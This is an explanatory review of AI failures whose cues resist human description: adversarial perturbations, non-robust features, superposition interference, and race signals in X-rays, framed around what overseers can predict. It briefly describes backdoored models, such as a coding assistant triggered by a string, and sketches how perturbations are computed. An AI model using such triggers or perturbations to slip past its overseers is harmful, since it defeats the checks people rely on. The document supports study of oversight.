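# AI failures that no human concept describes, and what oversight can do about them

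## What does it mean for a failure to have no human-legible description?

People who want to prevent an AI model's mistakes usually start by describing them. For example, they might say that the model misreads blurred photographs or gives worse answers in Welsh than in English. Some mistakes are hard to describe this way because the model's output depends on a property of the input, here called the cue, that people have no word for and, in some cases, cannot perceive. A failure is legible if a person can use a description of it to predict when it will occur.

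Legibility matters because an overseer, the person or team that judges whether a model is safe to use, often relies on an explanation of why the model acts as it does. The overseer approves or rejects the model on that basis. If the model fails because of a cue that cannot be described in the explanation, the overseer may approve it in good faith.

### Networks, features and ways to make them fail

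A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the colour values of a photograph, into a list of numbers, then turns that list into another, and so on through a series of layers until the last list gives the answer. A training procedure, not a person, sets the rules for this calculation by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the answers on example data are mostly right. The list that the network computes at one layer for a given input is its activation at that layer, and each entry belongs to one neuron.

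Researchers can inspect all of these numbers and may still not understand the system as a whole. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares researchers to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of every particle and force but could still fail to understand the system that the particles form.

To turn numbers into something readable, researchers look for features. A feature is a function that gives each input a number, such as how much dog there is in a picture or how French a text is. Inside a network, a feature usually corresponds to a direction, and the more of the feature an input has, the further the activation lies along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) rejects a definition that would require features to be understandable to people. It gives the example of AlphaFold,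 a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first.

The same researchers showed why features can be hard to pick out. They trained tiny networks to store five features in an activation of only two numbers. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged all five like spokes pointing to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with one another. With spokes of length 1, a feature present at full strength also registers at 0.31 on each neighbouring spoke. A cutoff removes these faint false readings as long as features rarely occur together. But if the first and third features are both present at full strength and the second, which lies between them, is absent, the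 second reads 0.62 and the other two read 0.19 each.

Researchers disagree about how well this picture fits large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trained network's features are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the jumbled neurons of a much-studied image model, and that people can now understand most neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled.

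Researchers in this field often study two kinds of engineered failure. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by computation, that makes a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast method for producing them. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code until a request contains a particular string. Models with backdoors are useful for practising audits because whoever planted the backdoor knows what the audit should find. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used such models to develop methods for auditing a model from its weights.

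### Four places where words can run out

Saying that a failure "has no description" is ambiguous. We may lack words for the cue in the input, the mechanism inside the model, the signal in the training data that caused the defect, or the bad behaviour itself. For a given failure, we may be able to describe some of these easily and others not at all.

In the best-known adversarial example, a classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a panda, but calls it a gibbon after a small perturbation. This describes the behaviour completely and is easy to check, but the cue that causes the behaviour has no such description. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the range between the darkest and brightest values, too fine for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Someone who compares the two pictures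 therefore sees no difference to describe.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction for mechanisms, between identifying an internal structure and interpreting it. Researchers may be able to locate a structure, measure when it is active, and alter it with repeatable effects on the output, yet still have no idea what it stands for. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a human concept: the part becomes active when the concept is in the input, and manipulating the part changes the role that the concept plays in the output. Researchers can't test either condition without a concept to start from, and they have none for a structure they have identified but not interpreted.

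A model's behaviour can be easy to describe even when its training data contains no signal that people can describe. Many defects come from a spurious signal, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. People can often name such a cue once they have seen it. In subliminal learning, by contrast, one model takes on a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. A person reading the data may therefore find nothing to object to, even if the trait is simple to state.

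Behaviour is usually easy to describe, even when it is strange. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal change that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter *a*. That description is short and exact, but hardly anyone would have thought to look for the pattern. Other behaviour is easy to notice but hard to explain. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo startled expert players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. Anyone can write down where the stone went, but according to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, the general concept behind the move is still not understood.

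An overseer can recognise the failure after it has happened from a description of the behaviour, but to predict it on a new input, they need a description of the cue or of something that reliably occurs with the cue.

### Degrees of illegibility

Cues can also defeat description to different degrees. The panda's perturbation is at the far end, since people cannot perceive it. Perturbations are not the only such case. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which record a smell as the joint response over time of an array of gas sensors, and a model trained on those recordings may rely on differences that no human sense registers. (Cues of this fragile kind that do predict the right label on ordinary data go by the name of non-robust features.)

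A milder case is a cue that people can perceive but have no word for. Russian has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers shown the two see the difference at once. Smells are harder to name, though the difficulty varies sharply between languages. A missing word is probably the least serious obstacle for an overseer, who can point to samples or coin a term. Hewitt and colleagues recommend coining new words for machine concepts.

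Other cues can be described in mathematics but not in everyday language. For example, the method of Goodfellow and colleagues works out whether raising or lowering each colour value in an image would increase the model's error, then shifts every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that does. This defines the perturbation exactly, but in terms of the model's own error, so an overseer needs a computer and access to the model, not just the picture, to use the description.

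Last, a description may exist but be too long to use. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. They observe that a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" can be well defined even though no human could use it.

Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to claim that very long descriptions are the normal case. Their argument is about a network's internal states, but it is easier to see with images. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible black-and-white images of 20 pixels. A pattern of failure marks each image as "errs" or "does not err", which takes one bit per image, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible patterns. There are far fewer short descriptions than patterns, so fewer than one pattern in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than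 the full list. At eight bits to a character, the full list would fill about forty pages. The argument is weakened by the fact that nearly all of these patterns are arbitrary scatter. Pierucci and colleagues concede the same about their own version, since a model does not use most of the possible distinctions. How many of the distinctions it does use have only long descriptions remains an empirical question.

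*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, counts how many neurons a language model must keep for each token, or word fragment, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This is only indirect evidence about legibility, but a person might be able to understand every neuron on its own and still be unable to follow an explanation of a single prediction, because it involves too many neurons.

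Length may be the main issue. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have some description in ordinary language, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". If they are right, few cues are illegible in principle, and the problem is mostly how much a particular reader can understand in the time available.

None of this applies to a defect that is easy to name but that nobody has thought of. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients and puts a small tag on its chest X-rays, and a classifier comes to rely on the tag as a sign of pneumonia. Any radiologist would understand the description "it goes by the hospital tag". Research on systematic errors deals mostly with defects of this kind. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin-lesion classifiers that do worse on darker skin, and *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic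 failure detection and explanation* (2026) lists the angle from which a medical image was taken. Such defects can do great harm before anyone notices them, but noticing them only takes someone who happens to look in the right place.

### A test by prediction

We can measure a failure's legibility by testing whether a person who has the description can predict where the model fails. Suppose a model errs on 200 of 10,000 images, and somebody proposes that it fails on pictures "taken at dusk". The phrase describes 300 of the images, and the model errs on 60 of those.

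| | Model errs | Model is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at dusk | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not taken at dusk | 140 | 9,560 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The description "taken at dusk" covers 60 of the model's 200 errors, or 30%. The model errs on 60 of the 300 images that fit the description, or 20%. Both numbers are needed, because "all images" would cover every error even though the model errs on only 2% of them, and a description that fit a single image the model gets wrong would have a 100% error rate but cover only one of the 200 errors. "Taken at dusk" is informative, since the model errs ten times as often on those images as it does overall. But it leaves most of the failure unexplained, because the other 140 errors are on images taken in other light.

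Research on explanations has long called this idea simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites a definition of it as how well a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses measures similar to the two numbers, scoring an explanation by its generality and its precision, and lets the person answer that they cannot tell. Language models now often take the person's place. To label a feature, for instance, one model writes a description from texts on which the feature is active, then uses the description to predict the activation on other texts. According to the subtitle of the 2026 paper, such simulators "can bypass explanations", in which case a good prediction is only weak evidence that the description is accurate.

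Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran the test with people. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed 15 computer science students groups of images on which it did badly. Some groups came from algorithms that gather similar errors together, others were errors drawn at random. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the model fails, and the researchers checked the 136 for which they could find at least 15 matching photographs. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object in general. Only 70 of the 136 passed, or 51%. (The cutoff is a strict one. "Taken at dusk" would fail it, with 80% accuracy against 98%.)

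The students often disagreed, too. All three students who saw a group gave the same description for only a quarter of the 40 groups that came from the algorithms. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images on display were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the rest. This is probably because the algorithms pick out errors, so a group may consist entirely of pictures of one sort that the model got wrong, even though it gets most pictures of that sort right.

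These were photographs of giraffes and broccoli, with no known exotic cue, and half of the descriptions were still wrong. Because bad descriptions are so common, a low score is only weak evidence that the cue is indescribable. In the dusk example, "taken at dusk" would score 30% and 20% under either of two explanations. The model may err when headlights shine on a wet road, in which case a more careful observer would have said so and caught 180 of the 200 errors. Or the camera may amplify its signal in poor light, leaving a faint grain in the picture, and the model may err on a pattern in the grain that no one can see.

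A description can score highly by predicting failures without naming their cause. If the grain were to blame, even a very successful phrase about dusk would stop working once somebody replaced the camera. Konforti and colleagues raise a related worry about tools that use an outside language model to write the descriptions. That model has no connection to the classifier's workings, so it may miss the true source of the error. They prefer classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the answer from those concepts alone, so that an overseer can trace an error to a concept the model got wrong. This helps the overseer, but it doesn't explain why the model got the concept wrong, and the reason could again be a cue without a name.

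Calling a cue "indescribable" is a stronger claim than calling it "unknown". A cue is unknown if no description that anyone has tried works, and one good description would make it known. It is indescribable if no description that the overseer could use would work, which no number of failed attempts can prove. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same distinction among the concepts that a machine has and people lack. People could learn some of these concepts with effort and a good explanation. The rest, which they call alien concepts, have no effective translation into human terms. They say the whole project of interpretability rests on the conjecture that networks contain few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour, and they offer no argument that it is true. Pierucci and colleagues, who lean towards thinking that networks do contain such concepts, allow that a structure with a clear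 causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

Stronger evidence requires a reason, independent of the test, to expect descriptions to fail. The panda example provides one, because people cannot see the difference and so could not apply even a good description of it by eye.

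## Do image classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that correlate with the right answer in ordinary photographs, and that classifiers use these patterns because they improve accuracy. When researchers first found such perturbations, most suspected that networks had blind spots, perhaps because of too little training data, and that better training would remove them. If the paper is right, a classifier can depend on patterns people cannot see even when the image is unaltered and the answer is correct.

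### Useful features and fragile ones

Take a task with two classes and write the label y as +1 or −1 and the value of a feature f for an image x as f(x). Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. They call a feature ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E means the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature is one that tends to agree with the label.

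Now suppose that an adversary may add a perturbation δ to the image, chosen from a set Δ of small changes to do the feature as much damage as possible. The feature is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label on average:

E[minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but under the worst perturbation its average agreement drops below zero, so the feature becomes evidence for the wrong answer.

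Ordinary training adjusts a classifier until its answers match the labels. A pattern matters only to the extent that it helps predict those labels, so training does not favor pointed ears over a faint speckle that predicts "cat" equally well.

### How weak hints add up

A calculation shows how a feature can be both very useful and very fragile. Suppose each label is +1 or −1, and each input consists of 10,000 numbers that vary independently, with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one number matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all the numbers leaves the mean at 0.02 times the label but divides the standard deviation by 100, the square root of 10,000. The average is therefore centered two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

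Shifting every number by 0.04 against the label moves the average from 0.02 on the correct side of zero to 0.02 on the wrong side. The shift is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in any one number, but accuracy falls to 2.3%. Under the definitions, the average's usefulness falls from 0.89 to −0.89.

We can see why training would produce such a fragile classifier by adding one sturdy number to represent a visible shape, with a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only this number is right 84.1% of the time, and the shift lowers this only to 83.1%. A classifier that weighs all 10,001 numbers to be as accurate as possible on ordinary inputs is right 98.7% of the time on those inputs, but only 8.7% of the time after the shift. Training that rewards only accuracy on ordinary inputs leads to the second classifier.

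No single number explains the decision, since each of the 10,000 weak numbers contributes almost nothing. The cue has a short description, "the average is above zero", only because every number tends to have the same sign as the label. If a random half tended to have the opposite sign, the best rule would be just as accurate, but describing it would require listing 10,000 plus and minus signs. The patterns in photographs are probably closer to this second case and would also need a long description.

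Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built a feature of this kind from the frog and truck images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Goh split the images into component patterns and found none that was clearly both useful and fragile. But when Goh added up many fragile, nearly useless patterns with the right signs, the result was a single feature that was both useful and fragile.

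Goh also found a flaw in the formal definition. Combining a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. Showing that a non-robust pattern carries information about the label therefore requires an experiment, because meeting the definition is not enough.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

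Ilyas and colleagues made training sets in which, as far as possible, only fragile patterns could help a classifier. Using an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they took each training image, say a cat, chose a target class, say deer, and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier classify the image as a deer. They then added the perturbed image to the new training set with the label "deer". To a person, it still looks like a cat with the wrong label. The largest perturbation they allowed, if spread evenly over the image, would change each colour value by about 2 steps out of 255.

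The researchers built a random-label set by drawing each picture's target class at random, so that its visible content had almost no connection to its label. They also built a shifted-label set, in which the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so that every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". A classifier that learned from the visible content of the shifted-label set would call real cats deer and get nearly everything wrong.

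Next they trained classifiers from scratch on these sets and tested them on real CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels. The classifier trained on the random-label set was right 63.3% of the time, and the one trained on the shifted-label set was right 43.7%. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs of animals in nine broad classes. Classifiers trained on the two mislabelled sets scored 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% for ordinary training. These scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories included are dog breeds. If each category has the same number of test images, a classifier that always predicts "dog" would score 58%. Neither mislabelled set would train a classifier to do that, though, because the random labels favour no class and the shifted labels put dogs in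 a different class.

Altering the patterns in the experiment changed the original classifier's answer, so its output depends on them. The patterns also carry information about real photographs, because a classifier that had little else to learn from could recognise real cats. That classifier's 43.7% accuracy shows how well a classifier can do with such patterns, but not how much of an ordinary classifier's 95.3% comes from them.

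A control makes the result for the shifted-label set more convincing. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the new classifier against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. Its answers matched these labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the faint patterns than from the visible animals. They then rebuilt the set using a classifier trained to resist perturbations, which should not depend on fragile patterns. A new classifier trained on the rebuilt set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected if it could learn only from visible content.

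Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Both are well above guessing, but the shifted-label result is ten points below the original.

### Taking the fragile patterns out

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a "robust" dataset with the fragile patterns removed. They used a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the classifier's last layer before the answer. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Any pattern the classifier ignored should still have come from the unrelated image, so it should not help predict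 the label.

They trained an ordinary classifier on this dataset. As a control, they trained another on a dataset made the same way but with a non-resistant classifier. The results below show accuracy on the real test images. Perturbation sizes are total lengths, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

| Training | No perturbation | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
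| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinary classifier much harder to fool, so at least part of the weakness comes from the data. But when Crawford and colleagues allowed every colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, a classifier trained on their version of the robust dataset was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found signs that networks trained on the robust dataset go back to using fragile patterns, perhaps because sturdy features are partly made up of fragile ones.

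### Why one perturbation fools several networks

A perturbation computed for one network often fools another trained separately, even if the second has a different design. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses one of these patterns affects all the networks that learned it. This would be hard to explain if each network had its own accidental weaknesses.

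"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether perturbations made to fool one network also fool others because the networks learn the same patterns. It trained networks of five designs on images that had been perturbed to make a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, predict a wrong class, and that were then labelled with that class. Some designs learned more from these images than others, as measured by their accuracy on real test images. The designs that learned most were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often.

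If this account is right, the photographs contain a real pattern that could be given a name. Like whiskers, the pattern correlates with actual cats, and different networks learn it. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which changes to an image count as small. They also conclude that people cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on such patterns.

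### Visible cues that leak in

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new classifiers might have learned from faint traces of visible features that the perturbations had introduced.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate the problem with a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation that can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0. Perturbing them all towards "cat" raises the average to 0.1, and a classifier can learn the feature's correct meaning from this difference. If the labels are instead shifted so that every dog is labelled "cat", the perturbation only moves the feature from −1 to −0.9. The classifier then learns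 that a strongly negative value means "cat", when in real images it means "dog".

Goh measured the leak using ten features from a simple classifier that provably resists small perturbations. A new classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on the real test images when trained on the random-label set, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the shifted-label set. The 23.5% is a minimum, since a more complicated set of sturdy features might reveal a larger leak. The 63.3% from the random-label set therefore overstates what the fragile patterns contribute, and the 43.7% from the shifted-label set is better evidence.

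In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five sets of medical images. The new classifiers reached 59% accuracy on images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. These scores probably include some leakage too, which affects how much weight to give them. However, the team also found separate evidence that the fragile patterns matter. Adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from using them, lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%.

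Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a classifier can learn to recognise real images from a training set in which every label is wrong, even if nobody has changed the images. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Suppose a mediocre classifier has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, and labels a horse in a green field "frog". A second classifier trained on such mistakes also learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it to recognise real frogs. People can see green, so learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that the cue is invisible. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the evidence that people cannot see the cue is that the perturbations were small and the shifted labels made the visible content misleading.

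### Perturbations with nothing behind them

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations carry no useful pattern. The method searches for a change to an image that makes one network give the wrong answer while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still give the right one. A change that reversed a pattern all the networks had learned would fool the ten as well, so the search avoids such changes.

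The resulting perturbations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Standard perturbations of the same size fooled the target 99.9% of the time and the fresh network 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then used the new perturbations to build a shifted-label set. A classifier trained on this set correctly labeled only 2.8% of real test images, compared with 33.2% when the set used standard perturbations. The classifier trained with the new perturbations had learned to give the visible animals their shifted labels, and it scored 70.8% when graded against those labels.

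Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white apart from a little noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule can solve the task and resist very large perturbations. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The same network was robust if training stopped early, so its weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

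Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results but replied that they had never meant to claim that every perturbation works through useful patterns. They argued that if even some do, fixing accidental blind spots would not solve the problem. They added that Nakkiran's result fits their account of transfer, since the perturbations that taught a new classifier nothing also failed to fool other networks. Nakkiran's result for standard perturbations, which limit how far each colour value can move, is less favourable to them. The new classifier scored 23.7% on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones, so it had learned more from the visible animals than from the faint patterns. Whether a classifier learns more from faint patterns than from visible ones seems to depend on how the perturbations are made.

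Crawford and colleagues estimated how often successful perturbations exploit patterns that networks share, and how often they exploit quirks of the target network. They showed each perturbed image to four networks identical to the target except for their random starting points. They then scored how much the four networks' combined answer changed, with 0 for no change and 1 for the typical difference between two real images from the classes concerned. When no colour value could move by more than 1 step out of 255, 64% of successful perturbations scored below 0.10, which suggests that they exploited a quirk. When the limit was 8 steps, 0.2% scored that low. Standard methods thus find mostly quirks when the perturbation is very small, and mostly shared patterns once it is large enough. The estimate assumes that networks with different starting points learn the same patterns, so a pattern that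 only one network happened to find would count as a quirk.

Small changes to an image also disrupt the quirks more easily than they disrupt standard perturbations. Crawford and colleagues generated perturbations by Nakkiran's method, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images slightly. The network returned to the correct answer in about 86% of cases, whereas with standard perturbations it kept giving the wrong answer 95% of the time.

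A quirk of this kind corresponds to nothing in the photographs, so there is no concept to discover. A complete description of it would only describe one network's weights. Even if an overseer learned to recognise it, they would have to start again after the next training run.

### Do other ways of training find the same patterns?

All of these classifiers learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should also be useful to a network that learns in some other way. They compared learning from labels with three methods that need none. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise.

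They made one dataset meant to contain only robust features and another only non-robust ones, following the matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network on each dataset with each of the four methods, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's activations. To score a type of feature, they divided this classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of the same training method on ordinary images, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the worst score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

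The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Non-robust features scored 0.645 with a network that learned from labels, but 0.141 with the diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Robust features scored at least 0.672 with every method.

Perturbations showed the same divide, transferring well between three network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. This casts doubt on the claim that networks find the same fragile patterns because those patterns are in the data. Li and colleagues call the patterns shortcuts specific to one training method, and compare them to a backdoor, where a meaningless mark can also predict the label.

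Li and colleagues' result does not refute the original definition of usefulness, though. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as a correlation between a feature and the label, which is the same regardless of the network. Li and colleagues measure how much a network can learn from the features by a given method. A pattern can predict "cat" well and still help little in filling in missing patches. Knowing that a diffusion model would have ignored the pattern also gives little reassurance to someone overseeing a classifier trained on labels.

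People use the concept of an ear to recognise animals, draw them, and notice when one is injured. A pattern that only helps a classifier assign labels has far fewer uses. Even if somebody named it, the name would probably be useful only for models trained in the same way.

### Interference between ordinary features

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, traced adversarial perturbations to interference between features in superposition. This interference is usually small, but an adversary can raise many overlapping features slightly so that their contributions add up. For example, if 400 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 1 to the reading for "dog" (400 × 0.05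 × 0.05), the same amount as a fully active "dog" feature would add.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the most effective perturbation for a simple network that receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer numbers, and must identify the class with the most evidence. To move the network's answer from class 1 to class 2 most efficiently, an adversary should change each piece of evidence in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with class 2's direction, minus how much it overlaps with class 1's.

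The rule gives a surprising answer when applied to five classes stored as the spokes of a pentagon. In this example, the evidence starts at 1.00 for class 1, 0.80 for class 2 and 0.10 for each of the other three.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Network's score before | Network's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.51 | −0.37 |
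| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.43 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now gives class 2 the highest score. The evidence changed most for classes 3 and 5, which seem irrelevant. Someone who looked only at the evidence for classes 1 and 2 would not understand why the answer changed.

Stevinson and colleagues trained many such networks and compared the perturbations that a standard search found with those the rule predicts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so nothing needed to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

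The same experiments suggest that perturbations can also transfer because the data leads different networks to arrange their features in the same way, even when the data contains no fragile pattern. When the pieces of evidence varied independently, networks with different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When the evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

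Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and vulnerability to attack affect each other, using small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. When features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in a real image classifier, ResNet18, so they counted active features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned list of features. At the network's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and strongly perturbed images activated 351. Interference would produce this increase, but the increase is weak evidence on its own, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more features to reconstruct any unfamiliar activation.

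The evidence from image classifiers is strongest in networks that represent the classes in few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues forced the information for CIFAR-10's ten classes through a narrow layer. They then checked whether overlaps between classes predicted how a perturbation meant to change one class into another would affect the remaining eight. With 2 dimensions the correlation was 0.89, but the network's accuracy was only 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation dropped to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79 depending on how strongly training pushed the weights towards zero, which makes a network use fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. Overlaps elsewhere in the network might explain more, but that is harder to test because researchers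 do not know in advance which features the earlier layers hold. Cammarata's doubts about how much superposition large networks contain also apply here.

Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that superposition could also explain why classifiers learn from images that look mislabelled. A perturbation that pushes one network towards "deer" would contain faint traces of many features that network uses, and a second network could learn from those traces.

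If interference is the cause, there may be no hidden concept behind a perturbation. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' examples, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the network's score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". These are all ordinary words, though the combination has no name. An overseer could in principle read the perturbation as a list of familiar features, each slightly raised or lowered. For ResNet18, by the autoencoder's count, the list would have about 350 entries at the last stage alone, and someone would first have to work out what each entry means.

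## Do such patterns cause failures when nobody is attacking the model?

In most of the perturbation experiments, a classifier failed because somebody had altered the image. Medical imaging provides much of the evidence on whether patterns that people cannot see also cause mistakes in ordinary use. Networks can tell a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, although doctors looking at the same X-ray cannot. This does not show that the pattern causes mistakes, because a network's activations can contain a signal that has no effect on its diagnoses.

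### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. Their three main collections held about 680,000 chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. They trained each classifier on one collection, then tested it on unseen images from that collection and on the other two. They also tried CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

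They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a Black patient gets a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen image of someone else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. On chest X-rays, one common network design scored at least 0.98 on images from the collection it was trained on and between 0.955 and 0.983 on images from other collections. The AUC for mammograms was lower, at 0.81.

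Radiologists tend to assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and a later test suggests that radiologists, at least, cannot. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The radiologists' guesses about race were barely better than chance. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the activations of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and written reports without being given anyone's race. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

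### Explanations that fell short

Gichoya and colleagues checked whether the classifiers relied on something doctors already know about. If so, that information alone should predict race about as well as the image does.

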